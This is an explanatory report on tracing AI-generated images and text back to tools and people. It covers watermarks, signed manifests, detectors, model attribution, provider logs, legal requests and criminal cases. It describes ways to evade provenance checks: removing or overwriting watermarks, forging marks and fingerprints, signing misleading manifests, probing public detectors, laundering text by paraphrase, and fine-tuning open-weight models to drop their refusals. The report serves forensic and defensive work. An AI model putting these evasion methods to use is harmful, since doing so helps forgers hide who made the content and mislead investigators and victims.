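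Other researchers have had more success removing watermarks. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) cite methods that do so almost perfectly in images and sound, with little loss of quality. They expect sophisticated opponents, such as governments and organised criminals, to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Microsoft helped to found C2PA and signs its own AI output, so it has little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

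Google's public detector helps the restaurateur check a picture, but it also lets a forger test whether he has removed the watermark. Young and colleagues warn that people can work out how a detector behaves by querying it repeatedly, and recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public. Google's daily limit and ban on bulk checking slow this probing.

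Adding a second watermark can also destroy the first. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), this suppressed the first mark in all eight methods tested, with much less visible damage than removal tools that rebuild the picture. The attack works best for someone who knows which method made the first mark, but a small program could identify the method from the picture alone with high accuracy. In *FiLM-CAM* (2026), adding a second mark reduced the share of the original bits that could be read correctly from 99% to between 50% and 54% across four methods, about what guessing would produce. The pictures still scored above 39 decibels on the usual measure of similarity, a level at which most people would struggle to see a difference.

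This can also happen innocently. If someone generates a picture with one company's tool and retouches it with another's, the second company's mark may wipe out the first. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark that tested watermarks against one another, found that stronger methods often erased weaker ones and that most marks did not survive a second application of their own method. The paper also suggests that some different methods could be used on the same picture, for instance one to show ownership and one for tracking. Companies would have to agree on which methods to combine, and there is no sign yet that they have.

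### Marks that blame the wrong tool

If a watermark is removed, the restaurateur loses a lead, but a forged one sends her after the wrong company. Susser and colleagues point out that a traditional watermark is meant to show that work is authentic, so it should be hard to forge, while an AI watermark is meant to show that work is synthetic, so it should be hard to remove. A designer who concentrates on preventing removal may leave the watermark comparatively easy to forge.

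Adding a second watermark both removes the original message and forges a new, readable one, so a picture made with one company's tool can appear to come from another's. This is easy with open methods, which anyone can apply. To forge a mark that depends on a secret key, someone has to steal the key, work out the method, or copy the pattern from a picture that legitimately carries it. Young and colleagues consider copying difficult but possible, especially with machine learning. If the copied mark includes an identifier, the detector will read it correctly, but the identifier will belong to a different picture, and the provider's logs would lead to the wrong person. Before the restaurateur accuses anyone, she should ask the provider to compare her picture with whatever it has on record for that identifier.

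Someone can also mislead people with a genuine watermark. Suppose a different restaurant really does have rats, and a customer photographs them. The owner opens the photograph in an AI editor, alters one floor tile and posts the result. A detector will correctly find an AI watermark, and the owner can cite this as proof that the scene never happened. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. They propose that checkers show a thumbnail of the original and the area that the AI changed, so that anyone can see that the edit affected a tile and not the rats. A manifest can hold that information, but a watermark that means only "made or edited with this tool" cannot. The customer's best defence is therefore to keep the original file from his phone.

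Detectors can also report a watermark in an image when nobody has added or forged one. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran TrustMark's detectors on 85 unmarked images and several altered copies of each. Depending on the version, the detectors reported a valid mark for between 6% and 15% of the images. This happens because the error correction that makes the mark so durable accepts any string of bits close enough to a valid one, and random bits sometimes are. The false marks vanished when the researchers required the bits to match the specific payload they expected. But 85 clean results are too few to show that false matches are rare. The researchers calculated that it would take 3,688 unmarked images without a single error to show that the rate is below 0.1%. An investigator who does not know what payload to expect can look up the identifier in the provider's records, where a random one will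 almost never match an entry.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* measured a false positive rate of 5.4% for SynthID on text, or about one human-written passage in 19. That figure depends on the version and settings the researchers used, and a company that runs its own detector can choose a stricter threshold. The restaurateur should ask for the false positive rate at the company's threshold before she relies on a positive result.

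Forgers can also alter an unrelated picture so that its fingerprint falsely matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried this with full knowledge of each method, changing no pixel by more than 4 of its 256 brightness levels. They succeeded with 87% of pictures against the method that had been best at recognising altered copies, and with 60% against another strong one. Older and cruder fingerprints resisted much better, with a success rate of 6% or less even after larger changes. The same quality that lets a fingerprint recognise a heavily altered copy also lets a forger make an unrelated picture match it.

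### Valid metadata that contradicts the watermark

*Authenticated Contradictions* shows how easily someone can produce a valid manifest that the watermark contradicts. The researchers generated 500 pictures with AI, put a PixelSeal mark in each, and signed two versions of each, with different manifests. One manifest disclosed that AI had made the picture. The other recorded only an edit in a photo program and left out the field that describes the source, as the C2PA standard allows. All 1,000 manifests were cryptographically valid, and all the pictures still had the AI watermark.

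The researchers then uploaded one of the pictures to Verify, the public checking page. With the honest manifest, the page reported that AI had generated the picture. With the other manifest, it presented the picture as a person's edit and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the signer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A forger who signed with trusted software would not trigger that warning. The contradiction survived compression, a small crop and the simulated screenshot in all 1,500 further copies.

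A checker that reads both signals can catch this easily. The researchers wrote one that compares the manifest's statements with the watermark, and it sorted all 3,500 test images correctly. They chose a strong watermark and controlled both the marking and the detection, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. With a weaker watermark, the misleading manifest might be the only signal left, and the checker would have nothing to compare it with.

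A contradiction of this kind can arise without dishonesty. A designer may generate a picture, retouch it in a program that does not look for watermarks, and export it with a manifest that covers only the retouching. The watermark is better evidence of whether AI was involved, since leaving out a statement is much easier than planting a secret mark. The manifest still helps identify the program that signed the file, so the restaurateur can write to both the company behind the watermark and the company behind that program.

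### How to read the signals together

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could find if a company such as Microsoft generated a picture in its own secure cloud and gave it a signed manifest, a watermark and a stored fingerprint. Allowing for attacks and errors, they listed 60 combinations of results. Twenty of them justify high confidence, and all twenty come down to two situations:

1. The manifest is attached, its signature is valid, and its hash matches the file.
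2. The manifest is missing or broken, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it whose hash matches the file.

Of the other 40, 28 support only low confidence and 12 support no conclusion at all. A fingerprint match alone never earns high confidence.

This standard is hard to meet. If a website has compressed the rat picture, the hash will not match, so even a readable watermark that leads to the right manifest will count as low confidence. Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results by default, since people tend to trust whatever such a tool displays, but that forensic investigators also have access to the weaker signals. A weaker signal is often enough for the restaurateur, because she needs a reason to write to one company instead of ten, not a result that will convince the public. The company can then check its own records.

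When the manifest is valid and matches the file, their checker stops without looking for a watermark. A picture with a misleading manifest of the kind in *Authenticated Contradictions* would therefore pass if the signer was on the trust list, so the restaurateur should test for a watermark even when the manifest is valid.

| Manifest | Watermark | Likely meaning | What the restaurateur should do |
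|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, discloses AI | Found, same company | The company's tool made or edited this exact file | Write to the company and ask it to keep its logs |
| Trusted, discloses AI | Not found | The tool may not add marks, or an edit removed the mark | Rely on the manifest and write to the signer |
| Missing or invalid | Found | A repost has damaged the metadata, or someone stripped it | Treat the tool as a strong lead and ask the provider to confirm |
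| Trusted, does not mention AI | Found | Someone edited an AI picture, or used AI on a real one | Look for an earlier manifest or thumbnail, and write to both companies |
| Discloses one company's AI | Found, another company's | The picture passed through two tools, or someone forged the mark | Write to both and accuse neither |
| Trusted, from a camera | Not found | The camera recorded a scene, a staged scene or a screen | Ask for the original file and other pictures from the same occasion |
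| Missing | Not found | Almost anything | Look for an earlier or larger copy and test that |

The table suits images, sound and video but not text, which Young and colleagues left out of their analysis because paraphrasing and short passages cause too many errors. A watermark detected in a long, apparently unaltered passage is still a reasonable basis for a letter to the provider. But the rival's fake review is only about fifty words long, and he may have reworded it before posting it, so finding no watermark would give the restaurateur almost no evidence about who or what wrote it.

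## Finding the origin when no mark is left

The rival's fake review has no detectable watermark, and many harmful pictures have lost theirs by the time a victim sees them. An investigator can still look in the content for patterns typical of the tool that made it, and can ask the provider to search its stored outputs. How well either method works depends on what happened to the item after it left the tool.

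### How output loses its marks

Much laundering is accidental. When a man reposts the rat picture because it disgusts him, the website compresses his upload and the manifest disappears. If he posts a screenshot of the whole page instead, the picture also becomes harder to match with a stored original. Pasted text keeps any watermark because the words don't change.

Translating a text replaces nearly all its words. If a neighbour uses a chatbot to read a forged letter in Polish, then passes on the Polish version, the original watermark is gone and the chatbot may have added its own. Paraphrasing has the same effect within one language. People paraphrase to avoid detection, but also for innocent reasons such as shortening a text.

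Someone can also regenerate the item with a second model. Image tools do this by adding noise to a picture and reconstructing it, and Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that this removes watermarks hidden in the pixels. The new picture may carry the second tool's manifest and watermark, which would lead the investigator to a company whose tool only made the copy.

Mixing AI output with human work dilutes the signal. The 200-word passage with 130 favoured words had a z-score of 4.2. If someone pastes it into a report with 1,800 words of human writing, the surplus of 30 favoured words stays the same, but the standard deviation rises from 7.1 to 22.4 and z falls to 1.3. A detector can avoid this by looking for marked stretches instead of averaging over the whole document. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta watermark whose detector works this way. It still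 detected the watermark with high confidence when marked text made up only a tenth of the document.

| What happens to the item | What usually disappears | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Repost through a website | Manifest | Watermark, match with a stored copy, the tool's style |
| Screenshot | Manifest, and often the match with a stored copy | Watermark, if the picture fills most of the capture |
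| Translation | Text watermark, word-for-word match | Meaning, and the translation tool's style |
| Paraphrase | Text watermark, word-for-word match, much of the style | Meaning |
| Regeneration by another model | Manifest, watermark, the first tool's pixel traces | The scene or story, and the second tool's traces |
| Mixing with human work | A clear result for the whole item | Marks and style in the generated parts |

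### What a classifier can tell

A classifier works whether or not the AI provider cooperates. Developers train it on large numbers of human and AI examples until it can distinguish them. It then gives each new item a score, often with a label such as "human", "mixed" or "AI". The score measures how much the item resembles the AI examples, so even a high score is evidence only that AI probably made the item.

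The best classifiers now make few errors on long, unedited text, and general-purpose chatbots have caught up with them. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, giving AI models one text at a time and asking who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram, a commercial detector, each identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, Gemini flagged one as AI-written and Pangram flagged none.

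Those results may not apply to the fake review, because the documents averaged 751 words, about fifteen times its length. Errors also seem to rise on newer text. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and other leading models flagged up to 5%. Nobody could check who wrote these articles, so some may really be AI-written.

The false positive rate also depends on which labels count as a positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI". GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label and its less confident verdicts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but that sample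 is too small to rule out a false positive rate of 1%.

Rewriting weakens detection far more. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a test in which researchers ran texts averaging 180 words through Undetectable AI, a commercial service that rewrites text to pass as human. For the texts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram's average score fell to 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale that runs up to 1. The correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's rankings of these texts fell from 0.74 to 0.19, so a second detector gives an investigator little help in checking the first. The rewritten texts were about a quarter longer and had a less varied vocabulary, which would matter little to someone forging reviews.

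Classifiers are worse at recognising writing that people have polished with AI than text that AI wrote from scratch. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Desai and colleagues tested, recognised AI prose in 81% of the texts where a person had supplied the ideas. This figure slightly understates the model's ability, because some of the edits changed only about 2% of the words.

Detectors can also be less reliable on text from unfamiliar kinds of model. Most language models write one word at a time, while diffusion language models refine a whole passage in steps. In preliminary experiments, *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) found that detectors built for word-by-word models missed far more of the text written by a diffusion model.

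The restaurateur cannot reliably tell by looking whether a picture is AI-generated. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which people identified AI images correctly only 62% of the time. They describe automated detectors as little better in practice, because ordinary processing of an image after generation still causes them to make errors.

### How the number of AI posts changes what a flag means

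Suppose a review site runs a classifier on 1,000 posts. The classifier catches 80% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 100 of the posts, the classifier flags 80 of them and 9 of the 900 human posts, so about 90% of its flags are right. If AI wrote only 10, the same classifier flags 8 of them and about 10 of the 990 human posts, so only about 45% of its flags are right.

In general,

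share of flags that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of posts that AI wrote, t is the share of AI posts that the classifier catches, and f is its false positive rate. When p is small, nearly all the posts are human, and even a low f produces many false flags. The table applies the formula to several cases, always with 1,000 posts.

| AI posts | Share caught | False positive rate | Posts flagged | Flags that are right |
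|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 89 | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 18 | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.5% | 15 | 66% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.01% | 10 | 99% |
| 10, mostly rewritten to avoid detection | 10% | 1% | 11 | 9% |

The last row shows that laundering harms honest writers as well as investigators. Rewriting removes the guilty posts from the flagged group but leaves the innocent ones in it.

AI text may realistically make up only a small share of a collection. A classifier in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) flagged 2.1% of British parliamentary texts from 2026 and 6.5% of Swedish ones from the 2025–2026 session.

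Unlike the site, the restaurateur tests a single review that she already suspects. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI wrote it, a flag from the same classifier raises that to about 99% (0.8 ÷ 0.81). But the flag, like a watermark hit, shows only that someone used AI, not that the complaint is false.

### Naming the likely model

Source-model attribution tries to identify which model made an item. Each model leaves unintended traces in its output, such as phrasings it uses often or faint patterns in the pixels.

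Attributing text to the company whose model wrote it works very well for the largest companies. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the source without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies. It correctly named the exact model version for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026.

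Many of the errors were false attributions to Claude. Fable and two other strong models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Chinese developers had trained on Claude's outputs. An investigator who trusted such a result would write to Anthropic about a text that its models never produced.

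*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a tool for identifying which family of models wrote a text. It uses five versions of one small language model, adapted separately to the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. ATLAS measures how well each version predicts every word of a new text and chooses the family whose version predicts best. It limits the influence of any single word so that one odd choice cannot decide the result.

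The test texts were 90 to 220 words long, much closer to the length of a review. ATLAS was right 99.7% of the time on the model versions and subjects it had trained on, 84% on newer versions of the same models, and 74% when the subject was also new, compared with 65% for the next best method. ATLAS always picks one of its five families, even when a text comes from another model. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, found the same weakness in book-length texts, where existing methods performed up to 70% worse on models they had not been trained on.

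For computer code, where text watermarks are weakest, style may be more useful. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a classifier that, given programs written by closely related models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, identified the right model more than 97% of the time.

Few of these tests measure how well attribution works after laundering. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025), for example, covers 18 languages but uses only unaltered text from seven known models. If a second chatbot has reworded the review, attribution will probably identify that chatbot as the source, because it produced the final wording.

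Images are easier to attribute than short texts. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, split each picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, used a small neural network to guess the source of each square, and combined the guesses. This method identified the right generator for 98.9% of pictures in a set with 25 generators and 95.0% in a messier set with 27, collected from many sources. The best earlier method reached 62.0% and 57.3%. A version trained on damaged pictures kept most of its accuracy after compression, resizing and cropping, but lost accuracy under heavy blur. The researchers did not test two kinds of damage together.

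The researchers also left ten of the 27 generators out of the network's training. The network could often recognise that a picture came from an unfamiliar generator, with a combined score of 0.875 out of 1. It failed most often on modified versions of a generator from its training, which it confidently assigned to a closely related one. According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), much of the earlier work on unseen generators dealt with older systems that are easier to tell apart.

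These benchmarks contain equal numbers of pictures from every generator, but the numbers on the internet are unequal. Suppose a site holds 10,000 pictures from a popular generator and 10 from an obscure one. If the method recognises 95% of the obscure generator's pictures and mistakes 0.5% of the popular one's for them, it will attribute about 60 pictures to the obscure generator, and only about 10 of those attributions will be correct. The restaurateur should therefore be more sceptical of a result that points to an obscure generator than of one that points to a popular generator.

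Style can sometimes identify a person as well. Fable 5.2 worked out who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. Rewording a text with AI only partly hid its human author, because the ideas stayed the same. The method depends on how much the person has published. Claude Opus 5.5 named fewer than 2% of the authors it reported not knowing, and it would probably not know a restaurant owner with no published writing.

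### Searching the provider's stored outputs

A provider that stores its outputs, or fingerprints of them, can check whether its system produced a particular item. It searches for the record closest to the investigator's copy, and that record can also show when the item was generated and from which account.

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposed searching a provider's stored outputs to identify text it generated. The search compares meaning as well as exact words, so it can match a reworded passage to its original. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still lists the approach among the effective defences against paraphrasing. But there seems to be no test from 2025 or 2026 of how well it works at the scale of a large provider, and the older evidence is mixed. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities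 of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of such a search by 75%. It was unclear whether the reworded passages kept their meaning, and a paraphrase that lost the intended message would be of little use to a forger.

For pictures, Kazempourradi and colleagues searched 98,985 product photographs for altered copies. They set each method to allow about one false match in ten million comparisons. The best freely usable fingerprint, a version of Meta's DINOv2, found 65% of the copies, and the best method overall found 75.5%. Compression and resizing barely affected the search, but cropping and rotation did. Meta's PDQ, a simpler fingerprint that companies use to share lists of known images, never ranked the right original first after a crop that kept 70% of each side or after a 15-degree rotation. Pictures pasted into a screenshot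 were the hardest to match, with a success rate of at most 18%.

The chance of a false match grows with the size of the store. If each comparison has probability p of a false match and the store holds N items, a search for an unrelated picture produces about N × p false matches. If p is one in ten million, a store of ten million pictures gives one false match per search on average. Google has marked about 180 billion images and videos. If it kept a fingerprint of each, even a false match rate of one in a billion would produce about 180 false matches per search.

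If the restaurateur can show that the picture was made within a particular hour, Google would need to search only about 20 million items, and the expected number of false matches would fall to about 0.02. Someone should still compare the pictures by eye, because similar pictures make the search less reliable. When Kazempourradi and colleagues left near-identical designs in their product catalogue, the share of copies that any method could find under a strict limit on false matches fell below a quarter. Image generators often produce several similar pictures from one prompt, but a match with the wrong one would probably still lead to the right account.

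A match shows that the system produced the item, but someone else may have written it. A person can paste an online review into a chatbot and ask it to correct one comma, leaving the provider with a nearly identical output. Comparing the time of the stored output with that of the earliest public post settles most such cases. If the output is older, the tool is probably the source, while a later output suggests that the user was working from published text. Very short texts remain difficult, since a chatbot may have written "The food was awful and I was ill for days" for many people.

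Such a store is also a privacy risk for everyone who uses the tool, most of whom have done nothing wrong. It records what they asked a machine to write, including letters about their health or their marriage. Providers that delete outputs after a short time protect these users but can no longer search those outputs. Storing fingerprints instead of full outputs reduces the risk, but some fingerprints can reveal the content they were made from. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that rebuilt recognisable images from fingerprints, including PDQ's.

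### When there is no store to search

Content from open-weight models is the hardest to trace because when someone runs a model privately, no company has a record to search. Zhang and colleagues add that the provider's usage rules and refusals don't carry over to private copies either, and that a fairly small amount of extra training can remove a model's tendency to refuse requests for harmful content. The people most likely to want a fake nude of Dana, the teacher, therefore have a reason to choose these models.

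Attribution still works to some extent, but identifying the model does little to identify who ran it. Meta reported in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times. Livne and colleagues note that model-sharing sites host hundreds of thousands of versions, many of them modifications of a few originals, and these modified versions are the ones their network confuses. If text from one of them is wrongly attributed to Claude or GPT, Anthropic or OpenAI will search its records and find nothing. The investigator cannot tell whether the text came from elsewhere, the company had deleted the record, or someone had reworded the output.

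The forger's own computer may hold an accidental record of how an image was made, because many image programs save the prompt, the settings and the random starting number inside each file. If the police seize the computer and find those details, they can run the same model again and should get nearly the same picture. That is strong evidence, but the police can get it only after they have a suspect.

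### Traces in models trained on AI output

Developers can also train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. The stronger model's provider usually has no copyright in those outputs to enforce, so it has to rely on its terms of use. A watermark can help the provider prove the copying, because some watermarks pass into the new model.

Sander and colleagues tested whether a watermark passes into a model trained on watermarked text. They had one model solve maths problems while watermarking its reasoning, then trained a smaller model on about 2,000 to 2,400 of the solutions. They fed the solutions back to the smaller model and recorded its most likely next word at each point. If the watermark had passed into the model, these predictions would lean towards the words that the secret key favours. The predictions leaned this way for all three watermarks tested,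 including Google's SynthID-Text. In the clearest case, TextSeal, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

The test needs the secret key, the marked training text and direct access to the new model's predictions, which a competitor may refuse. It also used well over a million predictions, so it doesn't show whether a single review by the new model would set off the original detector. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains that the strength of the trace depends on the share of marked text in the training data, the model's size and the training method.

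A positive result shows that the model learned from marked text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) frames the test as an attempt to reject the assumption that the model never had contact with the watermark. Rejecting that assumption doesn't show that the developer copied on purpose, because marked text circulates freely on the web and a developer who collected millions of pages could have picked some up without knowing.

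Whether a watermark survives training varies more among image models. *BitMark* (2025) reports that after a second model of the same design trained on marked pictures, the watermark was detectable in 99.7% of that model's own pictures, at a 1% false positive rate. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) found that marks mostly did not pass into latent diffusion models, a common type of image generator. These models compress each training picture before learning from it, which removed the mark.

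When a mark does pass from one model to another, it can mislead someone tracing a harmful picture. The restaurateur could find a genuine watermark in the rat picture, write to the company it belongs to, and learn that the company has no record of the image, because the picture came from a different model that had inherited the mark.

A model can also pick up the style of another model whose text it was trained on. Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six models whose developers had disclosed the source of their training text, and it identified the right source for all six. The evidence is weaker for models with an undisclosed history. ATLAS found that 85% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 most resembled Claude, but it could choose only between GPT, Claude and Gemini. In Desai and colleagues' test, Fable 5.2 could name any company and attributed 77% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot.

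### What a finding can support

A website that wants to label AI posts needs the least certainty, since it can remove a wrong label. It still needs a very low false positive rate, because a site that checks a million human posts a day at a rate of 0.1% would mislabel 1,000 of them. It should also give authors a way to object. A classifier is good enough for this if the site ignores "mixed" results and words the label as a probability.

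An accusation against a named person needs much more evidence. In May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for doing so. Desai and colleagues think Granta was only a few months early, because the newest models would give a reliable answer. Even so, the writer was cleared of misconduct and won the prize, and a classifier's verdict alone would have been a poor reason to take it away.

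A guess that is right three times in four is useful for guiding an investigation. If attribution suggests GPT, the restaurateur can ask OpenAI to search and preserve its records. If the guess is wrong, she has only sent an unnecessary letter. She should also write to the second most likely company if logs may soon expire.

Courts demand more, and American federal judges consider the known error rate of an expert's method. The error rates of classifiers come mostly from long, clean texts. The rival's lawyer would ask for the rate on fifty-word reviews that someone may have reworded, which nobody seems to have measured. He could also point out that detectors disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 news articles, 108 of which Pangram labeled "AI" and GPTZero labeled "human". A classifier's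 result might still support other evidence, such as a witness who saw the rival at work.

A match in stored outputs is easier to defend. Someone from the provider can explain how the system keeps its records and produce the dated original, and the judge can compare the two texts. If the provider's copy is identical and two hours older than the first post, the rival will struggle to argue that the review came from anywhere else, though he can still argue that the account was not his.

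## Getting from the AI tool to the person responsible

Even if the provider finds the rat picture among its stored outputs and links it to an account, the rival can still say that the account was not his. To answer him, the restaurateur needs to know who opened the account, who paid for it, and where the person was when they made the picture. The provider may have recorded all of this, but it may delete some records quickly and will rarely give any to a stranger who asks.

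### What the provider's records show

The account details are whatever the customer entered when signing up. Microsoft requires customers of Azure, its cloud computing service, to give an accurate name, location and contact details, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which it filed in a lawsuit over misuse of its image generator. A free app may ask only for an email address. Payment details are usually harder to fake because a bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity. The provider may also log the network address the person connected from. The internet company that assigned the address can often match it to a household or business, if it has kept its own records.

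The prompts and outputs show what the person asked for and received. If someone using the Wi-Fi in the rival's kitchen typed a prompt that named the woman's restaurant, the rival's denial becomes much harder to believe. But his staff use the same Wi-Fi, so she may still need a witness or his phone.

Many apps pass their users' prompts to a larger company's model, and that company's records may then identify only the app. Azure, for example, files stored prompts under the business customer whose account sent them, and makes that customer responsible for its own users. The restaurateur would have to make a second request, to the company that runs the app.

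According to Microsoft's complaint, Azure's OpenAI service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models, stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days so that Microsoft could detect abuse. It stored none for customers whom Microsoft had allowed to switch the monitoring off. Other providers set their own periods, and companies usually keep account and payment details much longer because they need them for billing. If the rival made the picture on 1 March and the restaurateur identified the tool on 25 March, a provider with Azure's rule would delete the prompt within a week. After that, it could still tell her who its customers were, but probably not which of them had made the picture.

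### How police and private claimants obtain them

American police get records from technology companies under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which requires more justification for more revealing records. A subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, is enough for a customer's name, address, network addresses and means of payment. For the content of messages, police need a search warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. While they prepare the application, they can require the company to preserve its existing records for 90 days, renewable once. Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbot prompts, but investigators in the best-known cases have used warrants.

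A private claimant has less power. The restaurateur can ask the provider to keep the record, but the provider may ignore her. To get the account holder's name, she has to sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the provider. Because the Constitution protects anonymous speech, many American courts want evidence that the claim is sound and give the account holder a chance to object before allowing the subpoena. If the 1986 Act covers prompts, the provider can give her the name but not the prompts, though she could still demand those from the rival once he is a defendant. English courts can order a company that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer.

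American online services that learn of child sexual abuse images must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. In January 2025 a police task force in Ohio received several of these reports about Austin Pittman's activity on Kik, a messaging app. He admitted using AI to turn pictures of real children into abuse images, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison for using AI*. The reports were about his Kik account, so the police did not have to trace him from an AI tool.

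### Two warrants to AI companies

Investigators who have a suspect can request records of what that person typed, but if they have only an output, as in the restaurateur's case, they have the harder task of asking which account produced it.

The FBI already suspected Simon Tuck, an Ohio man, when it obtained a warrant in January 2026 for his conversations with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. According to Court Watch, a news outlet that covers court records, the FBI's affidavit alleges that Tuck had spent months harassing the husband of a woman he exercised with. He allegedly made threats in the husband's name, sent false reports to the husband's employer, and made a hoax call that brought armed police to the couple's home. X returned the prompts for about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. The FBI also alleges that Tuck used Grok to write one of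 the reports to the employer.

The one prompt that Court Watch quotes describes a woman's hair and build without naming her, so X could not have identified the victim from it. The log became useful because the investigators already knew the people involved. In March a grand jury indicted Tuck for stalking, hoaxes and threatening communications. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio Man Charged with Stalking, Making Threatening Communications, and Submitting False Reports* (2026) lists no charge for the videos. This may be because the Take It Down Act punishes publishing such images, and Court Watch reports only that Tuck made them.

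The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data, sent to OpenAI in 2025, relied on ChatGPT output that a suspect had shared. Department of Homeland Security agents had been trying since 2019 to identify the administrator of a group of child abuse forums. He told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and pasted in some harmless exchanges, including a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character and a comic poem in the style of Donald Trump. The agents used these exchanges to ask OpenAI about the account behind them.

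Reports differ on what investigators asked OpenAI for. *Precedent*, an article on the German technology site heise, reports that they demanded the user's other conversations along with names, addresses and payment data, and that OpenAI returned a spreadsheet. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that they did not request identifying data because they believed they already knew who he was. Both articles say that he had revealed his identity through details he mentioned in conversation. Among other things, he had mentioned living in Germany and working for the military, which led agents to a 36-year-old man who had worked at an American air base there. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy. The case shows that investigators can ask a provider which user generated an output, but not that the answer would have been enough to find him.

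Such requests were rare at the time. According to heise, OpenAI reported about 31,500 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024. In the same period, it received 71 requests for user data and disclosed data on 132 accounts in response.

### Suspects who gave themselves away

Police learned of James Strahler, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, because a victim complained. A woman in Hilliard, Ohio, had received threats, real nude pictures of herself, and AI-generated sexual images. Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, an account based on court papers, that police questioned Strahler two days after she contacted them. He was a friend who had been consoling her about the messages, and he admitted sending them. When he continued, police examined his phone and found more victims.

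The phone held more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Matching each image to one of them would have been laborious, and prosecutors had little need to do it once he had confessed. He pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of children, and publishing digital forgeries. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

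In May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged two more men under the Act, in separate cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Cornelius Shannon published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and that Arturo Hernandez published about 113 albums depicting about 50. Beck reports that the FBI matched the profile picture on Shannon's page to his driving licence records. Hernandez had used anonymous email addresses, but according to FindLaw, a legal information site, the FBI says it linked him to the uploads through similar usernames on different sites, an Instagram account in his own name that included an email address associated with the uploads, and a network address that matched the town where he had gone to high school. All of this evidence came from the accounts that published the images.

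Steven Anderegg, whom the FBI arrested in 2024, allegedly made thousands of sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion. 404 Media reports that he allegedly sent images to a minor, and that investigators found the images on his devices, along with evidence of the prompts he used. If he ran the model privately, those prompts probably existed only on his devices.

### The Storm-2139 case

A signed manifest helped in one known case. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was generating prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities, with access keys that its customers had left exposed on a public platform. An access key, or API key, is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Microsoft traced the activity to a network it calls Storm-2139, and in December it sued ten unnamed people.

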